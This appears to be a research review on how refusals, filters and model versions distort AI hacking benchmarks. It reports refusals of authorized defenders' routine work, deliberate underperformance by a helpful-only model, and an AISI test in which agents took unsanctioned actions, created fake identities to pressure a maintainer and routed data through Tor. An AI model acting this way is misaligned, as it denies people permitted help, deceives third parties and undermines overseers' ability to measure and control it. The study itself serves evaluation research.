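Testers also have to choose how to score Fable 5 when Anthropic's filters flag a request, because the provider can either refuse it or pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares how several testers handled this. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. When refusals counted as failures, Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index hardly changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of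 graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

If a tester had allowed such substitution on Cybench, all 117 of Fable 5's attempts would have gone to Opus 4.8, and the score published for Fable 5 would have been close to Opus 4.8's own 76.2%. That score would look far more believable than 0% but would be just as uninformative about Fable 5.

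Scores are also hard to compare over time because companies change their filters between releases. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected the filters on Opus 5 to trigger about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, though the Opus 5 filters still block exploit generation. Anthropic also lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the filters on Fable 5 had restricted.

Fable 5 scored 7.3% on GlobeBench and Fable 5.1 scored 21.6%, but a looser filter would have produced much of that threefold gap with no change in skill. Fable 5 refused 80.2% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 refused 40.9%. On the tasks each model answered, they scored 36.8% and 36.6%. Fable 5.1 may still be the better model, since it answered far more of the benchmark and may have taken on harder questions, but the gap in overall scores can't show that.

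## Do refusals fall more heavily on some hacking skills than on others?

They usually do. Models that refuse tend to refuse exploit writing more often than the analysis that comes before it. Depending on the model, refusal rates for two kinds of task can differ by about one percentage point or by about 70, and one recent model refused two very different kinds of attack equally often.

### Refusal rates by stage

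Yang and colleagues tested nine models on 12 deliberately vulnerable web systems, using five tasks: gathering possible weaknesses, discarding those that didn't apply, choosing what to attack first, writing an exploit, and repairing a failed one. All six refusals came from the two exploit tasks: four in 324 runs of writing an exploit (1.2%) and two in 324 runs of repairing one (0.6%). Six is a small number, but if refusals were equally likely in all five tasks, all six would come from those two only about once in 250 times. Claude 3.7 produced three of the four refusals to write an exploit.

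Newer models can show a far larger difference. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) turned each of 430 known flaws into three requests, which asked a model to explain the flaw, write a proof of concept for it, or exploit it. A proof of concept is any demonstration that the flaw is real, from a simple crash to something close to a working attack. Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a working attack. The researchers counted explanations and proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe, and exploits and proofs of concept rated 3 or 4 as risky. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything.

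MobileCybench divides attacks by the attacker's position instead of by stage. In one setting, the agent writes a malicious app that attacks another app on the victim's phone. In the other, it writes a script that attacks the target app's server from an ordinary user's account. Zhang and colleagues counted 86 blocked turns in the 66 affected runs, all from the two Claude agents.

| Model | Malicious-app runs with a block | Remote-attacker runs with a block | Blocked turns |
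|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 of 52 (40%) | 3 of 44 (7%) | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 of 52 (42%) | 20 of 47 (43%) | 56 |

Opus 4.8 hit blocks about six times as often when writing malicious apps as in the other setting, perhaps because an app that attacks other apps looks like ordinary malware. Opus 5 hit blocks equally often in both settings, although it ran in the same scaffold with the same kind of verified access.

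### When defenders ask

Refusals also cluster in work that involves no attack. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an authorized event in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (tightening a machine's settings against attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis.

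Those rates are uncertain. Some of the categories may be small, since 7 refusals in 16 requests would give 43.8%. The detector may also have exaggerated the differences. It searched replies for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might contain. Three of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand, and their published agreement figures imply that about 35 of the 100 replies the detector flagged were not refusals. Such false alarms would be most common in tasks that involve talking about attacks, which are also the tasks with the highest refusal rates.

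### One skill, several refusal rates

A refusal rate can change even when the skill stays the same. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian et al., 2026) tested eight models on attacking websites, with 20 challenges and five attempts at each. In the simplest version, the agent faced a bare demonstration page that appeared to be at a real public site's web address. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of attempts, Gemini 3 Flash 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 13%.

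A harder version placed the same weaknesses in realistic pages that blended into the real site. On this version, GPT-5.2 refused 62% of attempts and GPT-5.1 Codex about 21%, while the other six models refused 5% or less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none, though it had refused every attempt on the easier version.

Jones and colleagues also tested a version without an attack, in which the agent studied features of a real site and planned a security assessment. GPT-5.2 refused 13% of these tasks, Nemotron Super refused 4%, and the other six models refused none. Jones and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to the switch from exploitation to planning, but the instructions also differed between the versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the skill.

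### Why refusals cluster

Vocabulary is the easiest cause to see. Campbell and colleagues searched the requests for 11 words that often come up in attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained one of these words and 11.2% of the rest.

These words account for fewer refusals than that suggests. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of them, so roughly 255 of the 291 refusals were for requests without them. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests a model would refuse. A classifier given only attack words and claims of authorisation scored 0.57 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while one given a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning scored 0.83. The models therefore seem to react to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones, and the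 words are only part of that resemblance. Requests to write an exploit will nearly always resemble harmful requests, while requests to sort through logs seldom will.

Telling the model that the work was authorised did not help. Requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or permission were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for the others. People may mention permission mainly when they want something that sounds risky, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the same requests without the mention were refused only 13.7% of the time. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for requests with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, seems to rest on about ten requests. In a companion article, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) reports that models were somewhat more willing to help with an attack already under way, but that this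 effect disappeared when requests included attack words or claims of authorisation.

How openly harmful a step is also matters. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives four versions of a request about one private codebase. The user asks the model to check the code for syntax errors, look for security flaws, write exploits for any flaws it finds, or do all of that and then find and attack other machines online. Each version leaves less of the attack for the user to do. A model that considered only how much of the attack it was being asked to do would refuse more as the work moved from analysis to exploitation. But models also react to stated purpose. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused a request with an openly malicious introduction but carried out the same actions when the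 introduction was different.

Some of the unevenness is deliberate. Anthropic's filters, for example, now restrict exploit writing more than the search for flaws. Saebo and colleagues recommend a similar policy, under which a model should always explain a flaw and always refuse to exploit it. A model that followed this policy perfectly would score 0% on exploit development however skilled it was, so a more effective safeguard would create a larger false lag. Proofs of concept fall between explaining and exploiting, and people disagree about where to draw the line. When two of the study's experts rated the same proof of concept, they agreed on whether it was safe or risky only 82% of the time.

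Long tasks also give a filter more chances to step in. Suppose a filter blocks any single request with probability *p*, and that each request is independent of the others. A run of *n* requests then meets at least one block with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each request independently has a 1% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one block is about 10% over 10 requests, 40% over 50 and 63% over 100. A filter that rarely interrupts short tasks can therefore interrupt most long ones. In practice the requests aren't independent, because a filter that reads the whole conversation may block more readily as evidence of an attack builds up. Saban and colleagues found that two Claude models refused more often when an answer depended on something over 40 turns back, which fits this explanation. The contrast between PentestEval, where a model writes each exploit in a single answer, and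 MobileCybench, where an agent works for up to two hours, also fits, but it is weak evidence because the two benchmarks tested different models.

A refusal can also lower the score for a skill that the model never refused to use. In an attack made of linked steps, an agent that declines to write the exploit never reaches the step of moving through the network, so it scores zero on both. Testers can avoid this by testing each step separately. Yang and colleagues started each stage from an expert's answer to the previous one, and Saebo and colleagues gave the model a fresh start for each request.

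Another experiment by Saebo and colleagues shows how much an earlier step can matter. They asked two open-weight models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept to start from. For the 27 proofs of concept closest to a full attack, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded 26 times with the proof and 15 times without it, while MiMo V2.6 Pro succeeded 26 times with it and 21 times without. In a test that links the two steps, a model that refuses to write the proof of concept has to attempt the exploit without one, which is harder.

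### A lag that does not exist

Uneven refusals can make a model look weaker at one skill than it is. For example, a hypothetical model can solve 60% of the tasks in each of three skills, so it has no real subskill lag. It refuses none of the tasks in finding vulnerabilities, 5% of those in triggering a known bug, and 40% of those in developing an exploit. Within each skill, it is equally likely to refuse easy and hard tasks, and the testers score each refusal as a failure.

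| Skill | True ability | Refusal rate | Calculation | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | 60% | 0% | 60 × 1.00 | 60% |
| Triggering a known bug | 60% | 5% | 60 × 0.95 | 57% |
| Developing exploits | 60% | 40% | 60 × 0.60 | 36% |

The 24-point gap between the model's scores for finding bugs and for exploiting them comes entirely from refusals. Dividing the exploit score of 36 by 0.60 would raise it to 60 and remove the gap. Without that correction, the published scores make the model look good at finding bugs but weak at turning them into attacks. Security teams would find that believable, since exploit development is hard for people too.

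The same arithmetic gives a test for real data. If two skills are really equal and refusals alone account for the gap, then the refusal rate for the weaker one must be

*r* = 1 − (lower score ÷ higher score)

when the model refuses nothing on the stronger one. In the example, *r* = 1 − 36/60, or 40%. If the actual refusal rate is well below the required one, refusals can't be the main cause.

### Checking real gaps

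Refusals don't explain the gap between skills in PentestEval. The models' average score was 0.55 for discarding weaknesses that didn't apply and 0.26 for writing exploits that worked. Refusals could account for that gap only if the models had refused about 53% of the exploit-writing tasks, but they refused 1.2%. Yang and colleagues also reran the refused tasks, so even those refusals didn't affect the scores.

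The gap is hard to interpret because one stage's score measures how closely a model's list matches the experts' list, while the other's counts exploits that worked. The models also averaged only 0.25 at choosing what to attack first, a task they never refused, so low scores were common even without refusals.

Refusals could matter most for Claude 3.7. If the 324 runs were split equally among the models, Claude had 36, and its three refusals were about 8% of them. Claude scored 11% for writing working exploits. Even if all three refused runs had produced one, its score would have been about 19%, still far below Qwen-Max's 44%, so refusals can't explain why Claude did worse.

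In CyberDualEval, by contrast, each of the five strictest closed models scored 0% on exploit development because it refused every request to write an exploit, so refusal could explain its entire lag behind analysis. The three open-weight models show what can happen without refusals. On the tasks that Saebo and colleagues could check automatically, these models succeeded on 62% to 68% of safe requests and 59% to 64% of risky ones, so none of them did more than nine points worse on the risky requests.

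The closed models may still have a real lag at exploits. The open-weight models are different models, so their results may not carry over. The comparison also favours risky requests, because the agent received a description of the flaw when it had to write a proof of concept or an exploit, but not when it had to find and explain the flaw. The tasks lean towards web software. Of the 86 exploit tasks that the researchers could check, 60 came from a collection of vulnerable web applications and services, and none came from CyberGym's memory-safety bugs. The small gap is therefore weak evidence about binary exploitation.

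In MobileCybench, uneven refusals may have made a skill gap look smaller than it is. Opus 4.8 broke a security rule in 15 of its 52 malicious-app runs (29%) and in 8 of its 48 remote-attacker runs (17%). Most of its blocks came in the malicious-app runs, so its real lead there is probably larger than 12 points. Even if all three blocked remote-attacker runs would have succeeded without the block, its remote-attacker score would rise only to 11 of 48 (23%), still below its malicious-app score.

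Remote attack looks harder than writing malicious apps for every agent in this benchmark, including those that never refused. Without access to the source code, GPT-5.6 Sol, which never refused, broke a rule in 54% of the apps when it wrote malicious apps and in 17% when it attacked remotely.

### How much the answer varies

The gap in refusal rates between hacking skills has varied widely from model to model. It seems to depend less on a model's age than on whether the provider runs a filter and what that filter blocks.

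Refusals were patchy among models from 2024 and 2025. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of malicious-code prompts, describes a 2024 test called RMCBench in which 11 models refused only 28.71% of 473 requests for malicious code. They refused 40.36% of requests that described the code in words and 11.52% of those that supplied code to work from. Similarly, models in PentestEval refused to write exploits slightly more often than to repair them. Erdem found no refusals at any phase of an attack, from reconnaissance to the steps after a break-in.

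By 2026 the spread had become much wider, largely because of filters on the closed models. Five of the closed models in CyberDualEval refused every risky request, while the open-weight models in the same study refused almost none. The two Claude models in MobileCybench were blocked in 25% and 42% of their runs, and the other three models had no recorded refusals. These figures don't form a trend, because the studies used different tasks and different ways of detecting refusals. But refusals differ so much between models that one model's refusal rate for exploit writing can't be used to correct another model's score, even when both come from the same company, as with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, only one of which refused unevenly.

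Refusal rates differed by model even among the 2024 models in the defenders' study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from a single fact about each request, using the model that answered gave a score of 0.62, and using the type of task gave 0.57.

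## Which versions of a model do developers and governments test?

Developers and government institutes often test versions of a model that the public never gets. A company can relax or switch off the filters around a model, or train a version that refuses less, and each choice can change the score. It isn't always clear from published results which version was tested.

### From the public model to the helpful-only model

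Four versions matter most. They differ in whether provider filters and learned refusals remain.

| Version | Who gets it | Provider filters | Learned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded model | Anyone | On | Present |
| Model under trusted access | Security users whom the company has approved | Some or all relaxed | Present |
| Model with filters off | The company's staff, government institutes, some outside testers | Off | Present |
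| Helpful-only model | The company's staff, some outside testers | Normally off | Absent, if the training worked |

Trusted access changes what the company's servers let through, but not the model itself. The two programmes that Wang and colleagues used for ExploitGym, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, therefore left learned refusals in place. The team counted 36 refusals from GPT-5.4 and 23 from GLM-5.1, which solved only four tasks. Even if GLM-5.1 had solved every task it refused, its score would have risen only from 0.4% to 3.0%.

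How far a programme relaxes its safeguards depends on the company, the user's status and the date. Requests from verified accounts can still be blocked, as happened with the account used for MobileCybench. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, says that approved users can get relaxed biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1, but that relaxed cyber safeguards will follow "in the near future". Two scores from verified accounts may therefore come from different filter settings.

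Developers sometimes give approved users a separate model. IT Pro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Cyber as a limited preview for security professionals. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up over earlier frontier models, but the public had no access to the model to check this result.

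Government institutes can get more access than approved customers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that developers let the institute disable their cyber filters because it is a trusted testing partner. Comparing a model's scores with the filters on and off shows their effect if nothing else changes. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. If the two models score differently under the same test conditions, the safeguards around them probably caused the difference.

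Removing learned refusals means changing the weights. Anthropic makes a helpful-only version of a model during its development. OpenAI has given government testers a checkpoint, or saved copy from some point in training, "with reduced refusals". That wording suggests the checkpoint still refuses some requests, so it may not be fully helpful-only.

Phrases such as "no safeguards" can describe more than one of these versions. Anthropic uses nearly the same words for Mythos 5.1 and for the helpful-only version, but Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so it still has its learned refusals. Anthropic's June 2026 system card likewise refers to an "unsafeguarded" Mythos 5. Wang and colleagues use "with safeguards disabled" to mean only that the filters are off.

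Filters and learned refusals also overlap, so the effect of removing only one is easy to misread. Suppose a test has 100 equally difficult tasks and a model solves half of those it attempts. The provider's filter would block 60 tasks, and the model would refuse 40, including 30 that the filter would also block.

| Condition | Tasks attempted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on, learned refusals present | 30 | 15 |
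| Filter off, learned refusals present | 60 | 30 |
| Filter on, learned refusals removed | 40 | 20 |
| Filter off, learned refusals removed | 100 | 50 |

Turning the filter off raises the score by 15 points, and removing the learned refusals raises it by 5. Doing both raises it by 35, because 30 of the tasks become possible only when both obstacles are gone. Refusals still lower the score by 20 points for a tester with trusted access, who might see the score double and conclude that refusals no longer matter.

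### Who tested what in 2026

The table lists cyber tests whose published documents include at least some of the test conditions. "Not stated" means the relevant part of the document doesn't include the information.

| Date | Tester | Model | Version | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Not stated | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Irregular | GPT-5.5 | Not stated | Not stated |
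| April 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | GPT-5.5 | Launch checkpoint, plus one with reduced refusals | Some occurred, no count |
| April 2026 | AISI | GPT-5.5 | Had the same two kinds of checkpoint, but which one produced the scores is not stated | Not stated |
| 2026 | Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | Trusted access | 36 from GPT-5.4 |
| 2026 | Wang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not stated | Not stated |
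| July 2026 | AISI | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Developers' cyber filters off | No count in the *Incident Report* |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Final version, without the extra safeguards of Fable 5.1 | Refuses malicious coding requests about as often as recent Claude models |

The first four rows come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. CAISI's experts worked mainly with launch versions of the model and switched to a version with reduced refusals when they met a refusal. They found the model marginally better than GPT-5.3-Codex on tasks that included finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The card doesn't give the number of refusals, so readers can't tell how much of this assessment depended on the version with reduced refusals.

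AISI's scores put a tighter limit on how much refusals could have lowered GPT-5.5's results. The model succeeded on 100% of the easier narrow tasks, so refusals can't have lowered its score there. On expert tasks, it succeeded 66.7% of the time with one attempt and 90.5% with up to five. If those figures came from the launch checkpoint, refusals lowered the single-attempt score by at most about 33 points. The model also can't have refused more than about a tenth of the expert tasks on every attempt, because it solved the rest at least once.

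Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 98% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 92% at vulnerability research and exploitation, and 54% at evading detection. Refusals alone would explain the 38-point gap between exploitation and evasion if the model had refused about 41% of the evasion attempts and none of the others. The model solved every evasion challenge at least once, so it did not refuse any challenge every time, but it may have refused some attempts. Irregular treats at least part of the weakness as real, since it lists operational security among the abilities the model lacks for real-world attacks. Without a refusal count or the version tested, outsiders cannot check how much of the gap came from refusals.

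The scoring rule affects how visible refusals are. In OpenAI's own network exercises, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in any of 16 trials. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios. A model that refused half its trials at random and succeeded in half of the rest would fail all 16 only about 1% of the time, so its refusals would almost never affect the result. On CVE-Bench, a set of web vulnerabilities, OpenAI instead measures how consistently a model succeeds over three runs. The same refusals would halve that score. If a model looks strong in the exercises and weak on CVE-Bench, part of the gap could come from these rules.

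The same system card reports refusals more openly in its biology section than in its cyber section. For one set of questions about laboratory work, OpenAI gives both the ordinary score and an upper limit that counts every refusal or partial answer as correct. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested the model's biology skills with the provider's biological filters off, says a high refusal rate limited its analysis of one benchmark. Since the filters were off, the refusals presumably came from the model's training. The cyber section has no comparable figures.

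Anthropic decides case by case which configuration to test. It uses Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5.1 to measure what ordinary users get, and it says that it marks which one it used. In its headline cyber results, Mythos 5.1 has a large lead over Claude Opus 5 on almost every test, including ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 is also somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. If Opus 5 refused some of the tests, part of the lead could come from willingness rather than skill.

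For some other risks, Anthropic tests the helpful-only version. In a simulated campaign to influence public opinion, that version scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern about manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and its targets were simulated people. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Harmlessness training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, so an evaluator with both can directly measure the effect of learned refusals.

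Scores for models from different companies are hard to compare because the companies offer different kinds of access. Wang and colleagues, for example, name no trusted access programme for Google. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 12 ExploitGym tasks and often stopped early after classing the bug as unexploitable. Claude Opus 4.7, tested under Anthropic's programme, often stopped early for the same reason and solved only seven, although the older Opus 4.6 had solved 15. Results from trusted access can't show whether Opus 4.7 was wrong about those bugs or whether its safety training made it quicker to stop.

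### AISI's tests of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI compared a new simulated network with an existing one. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with the developers' cyber filters off and with open internet access, which let the agents download tools as a human attacker could.

On 28 July AISI's security monitoring noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, who refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI says its investigation found no resulting harm.

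*UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, from eSecurity Planet, reports Anthropic's response that the evaluation had removed many of the protections in the company's production systems. *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, from Pinsent Masons, points out that the test instructions also set no limits on how the agents could use the internet. AISI acknowledges that its configuration enabled the behaviour to some degree. But nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, so filters that block harmful requests from users may not have stopped actions the agents chose themselves. AISI didn't check this by running the same tests with filters on.

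The July conditions could push a measured score in either direction. Scores should be higher with the filters off. Internet access can raise them too, because an agent can download a tool the testers forgot to install or reach the flag with little of the skill being tested. AISI also misconfigured the task in some runs, so it wrongly appeared impossible to complete within the intended limits. A failure in one of those runs isn't good evidence that the model lacked skill.

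AISI's planned changes will also affect scores. Testers will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and AISI is building finer access controls into its simulated networks. An agent that can't download a tool may score lower unless testers install it in advance. AISI is also adding monitors that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. If a monitor, like a provider's filter, blocks a legitimate step by mistake, the run may fail for reasons unrelated to skill. Testers would need to count these interruptions the way they count refusals. Checks that each task can be solved by its intended route should remove some false failures.

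A model tested under the new rules could therefore score differently from one tested in July even if they were equally skilled. Retesting an older model under the new rules would show how much of the difference came from the rules. AISI's other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls, so their results should be easier to compare over time than results from the simulated networks.

On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and described the work that remained. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. AISI has also studied this kind of behaviour in simulations, where an agent has no real maintainer to deceive. A 28 September post reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. These simulations measure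 how readily a model exceeds its instructions, so a high rate shouldn't count as a high score for hacking skill.

### Access disputes since September

AISI depends on voluntary access, which became less certain in September 2026. Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the company said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said the institute still tested some of the most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra.

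On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed it, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

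The reports describe a delay more clearly than a permanent ban. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to review American models before partners received them, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra fits that account if US testers saw the model first. The British government said that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. By 26 October, AISI's website listed no posts evaluating Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. AISI may still have had access, since it doesn't publish every test immediately.

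If AISI could test new closed models only as an ordinary customer, it would measure them with their filters on. This would lower scores most in exploit development, where default filters cut GPT-5.5's score on ExploitGym to zero. AISI's estimates of how fast hacking ability is growing would either have a gap or mix scores from models with and without filters. A forecaster could mistake the drop caused by mixing scores for a slowdown in hacking ability.

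Filters would also distort comparisons between open-weight and closed models. AISI found in 2026 that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If AISI had to test closed models with the filters on, those models would score lower, and the open-weight models, which testers can run without a provider's filter, would seem to have caught up.

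### Is a helpful-only model a fair stand-in?

Only a version without learned refusals can show how a model would do on the tasks it normally refuses. But that version has different weights, which make it a somewhat different model, so testers can't assume that refusals account for the whole difference between the two versions' scores.

Developers may make a helpful-only version from a checkpoint saved before the ordinary model is finished. It would then lack whatever skill the ordinary model gained later, and its score would understate what the finished model could do without refusals. Similar small differences affect ordinary testing. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 checkpoints that differed slightly from the released model and planned to repeat its tests on the final one. OpenAI describes its launch checkpoint as representative, but the cyber section of the system card doesn't explain how the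 version with reduced refusals was made or how close it is to the launch version in skill.

Helpful-only training does not always remove every refusal. The helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, to a lesser extent, Claude Opus 4.5 still refuse some harmful requests, so testers need to check for refusals even in helpful-only models.

The training can change other behaviour as well. A common method is to give the model many examples of compliance with harmful requests, then reward it for complying. Experiments with Claude and Qwen models have linked this method to side effects, including hostile or power-seeking statements and poor obedience to instructions to refuse. The same amount of further training on harmless examples didn't produce the hostile statements, so the examples of compliance seem to matter more than the extra training. Some side effects shrink when developers also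 train the model on a detailed description of the character it should have.

Several helpful-only models go along with users who express delusions. This side effect could lower their hacking scores, because a model that questions people less might also accept a false lead in the task instructions and waste time on it. This is speculation, since the experiments involved conversations, not hacking.

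Helpful-only models may also underperform on purpose. In an arithmetic test, Claude Opus 4.5 received documents suggesting that a good result would interfere with a goal in its instructions. The helpful-only version deliberately answered badly much more often than the ordinary version, which often identified the situation as a test and rejected its premise. Most other helpful-only models in the experiment underperformed no more than their ordinary counterparts. Hacking tests rarely include such documents, so this probably has little effect on typical scores, but testers could be wrong to assume that a helpful-only model always performs as well as it can.

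Testers can check whether a helpful-only version has lost skill by comparing it with the ordinary version on tasks that neither refuses. Suppose the ordinary version, with its filters off, refuses 20 of 100 exploit tasks and solves 40 of the other 80. The helpful-only version refuses none. It solves 36 of those 80 tasks and 8 of the 20 that the ordinary version refused.

| Way of scoring | Tasks solved out of 100 |
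|---|---|
| Ordinary version with filters off | 40 |
| Helpful-only version | 36 + 8 = 44 |
| Ordinary version, with the helpful-only version on refused tasks | 40 + 8 = 48 |

The combined score of 48 suggests that learned refusals lowered the model's score by eight points. Comparing the two totals gives only four, because the helpful-only version did worse on the tasks that both versions attempted, which suggests that it lost some skill or had bad luck. If it really is weaker, it may have failed some of the refused tasks that the ordinary version could have solved, so even eight points could be too low.

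CAISI's experts similarly switched to the checkpoint with reduced refusals only after the ordinary version refused a task. This preserves the ordinary version's full skill on the tasks it doesn't refuse, but it depends on noticing every refusal. If safety training makes the ordinary version stop early and wrongly report that a bug is unexploitable, the tester has no reason to switch versions and records the task as a failure of skill.

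## Can fine-tuning bring out skill that prompting misses?

Fine-tuning sometimes brings out skill that prompting misses. Researchers have built models that hide a skill and then recovered it with fine-tuning, although nearly every attempt failed against one method of hiding it. In 2025, two teams fine-tuned ordinary open-weight models on hacking tasks, and the models gained little. The remaining failures looked more like general trouble with long tasks than hidden hacking skill.

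### Why a willing model can still do badly

A helpful-only model may still score below its ability. One reason is that hacking tests require the model to type commands, read long tool outputs and keep track of time. A model with little practice at this can fail a task even if it understands the technical content.

A model may also perform below its ability during fine-tuning. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three ways this could happen. A model may underperform on purpose to look safe, which researchers call sandbagging. It may keep some aversion to harmful tasks after helpful-only training. Or it may imitate how a person would do the task and miss a strategy that suits a machine better. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants,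 so an agent that copied the humans would probably have done worse.

Fine-tuning could fix all of these problems. Testers can give the model good solutions to copy (supervised fine-tuning), or let it attempt tasks and reward its successes (reinforcement learning). But fine-tuning can also teach the model new skills. Suppose a model's score on exploit tasks rises from 10% to 40% after it trains on a thousand similar tasks. Testers can't tell from the two scores whether the model already had the skill or learned it during training. If it already had the skill, most of the lag was an artefact, but if it learned the skill during training, the lag was real and training closed it.

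Redwood Research expects a model to stop holding back after fine-tuning on only a few examples, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn. Learning a complicated new skill usually takes more examples, so a large gain from a handful suggests that the model already had most of the skill.

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so an attacker could reach the 40% whether training revealed the skill or taught it. If the model is closed and outsiders can't fine-tune it, the 10% may be nearer to what they would get.

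### When each method gives a reliable upper limit

Developers often want a score that the model won't exceed in use. Prompting a helpful-only model to get one takes less work than fine-tuning, because the same model can be used for every test. According to Redwood Research, the score is a reliable upper limit only if the developer has thought of all the likely ways the model could underperform, and can argue that helpful-only training removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely.

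Whether training removes a behaviour depends on how often the behaviour shows up during training. Helpful-only training should remove a general dislike of harmful tasks, because the dislike will show up throughout as long as some of the training tasks are dangerous. A model that sandbags only on a few strategically important tests may never do so during that training, in which case the habit would survive.

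Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging. The model may be unable to work out a sandbagging strategy, its scores may follow the trend set by earlier models, or it may pass easy tasks and fail hard ones as expected. The last kind is hard to use for hacking skills. It is unusual for a model to program very well but exploit bugs badly, but a model that is really weaker at exploitation would show the same pattern.

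When Redwood Research wrote the analysis, it thought models couldn't yet sandbag in such a targeted way, so it considered prompting a helpful-only model enough. That assumption is less safe now, given how the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in the arithmetic test.

Fine-tuning on the skill itself doesn't require assuming that sandbagging is unlikely, but it does require that a model that holds back on the test tasks also holds back on the training tasks. Otherwise, training has nothing to correct. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the test tasks, training won't correct this. Similarly, a model that held back only on attacks against an operating system's kernel would keep doing so after training on web tasks.

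The training must also penalise the model for holding back. Human graders can't penalise a poor answer if they can't tell it from a good one, and human demonstrations can't bring out a strategy that no human demonstrated. CTFs avoid much of this problem because a captured flag proves success without anyone judging how the model got it.

Reinforcement learning has a further weakness, which researchers call exploration hacking. Training can only reward what the model tries, so it doesn't strengthen a promising approach that the model never tries.

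### Models that hide a skill

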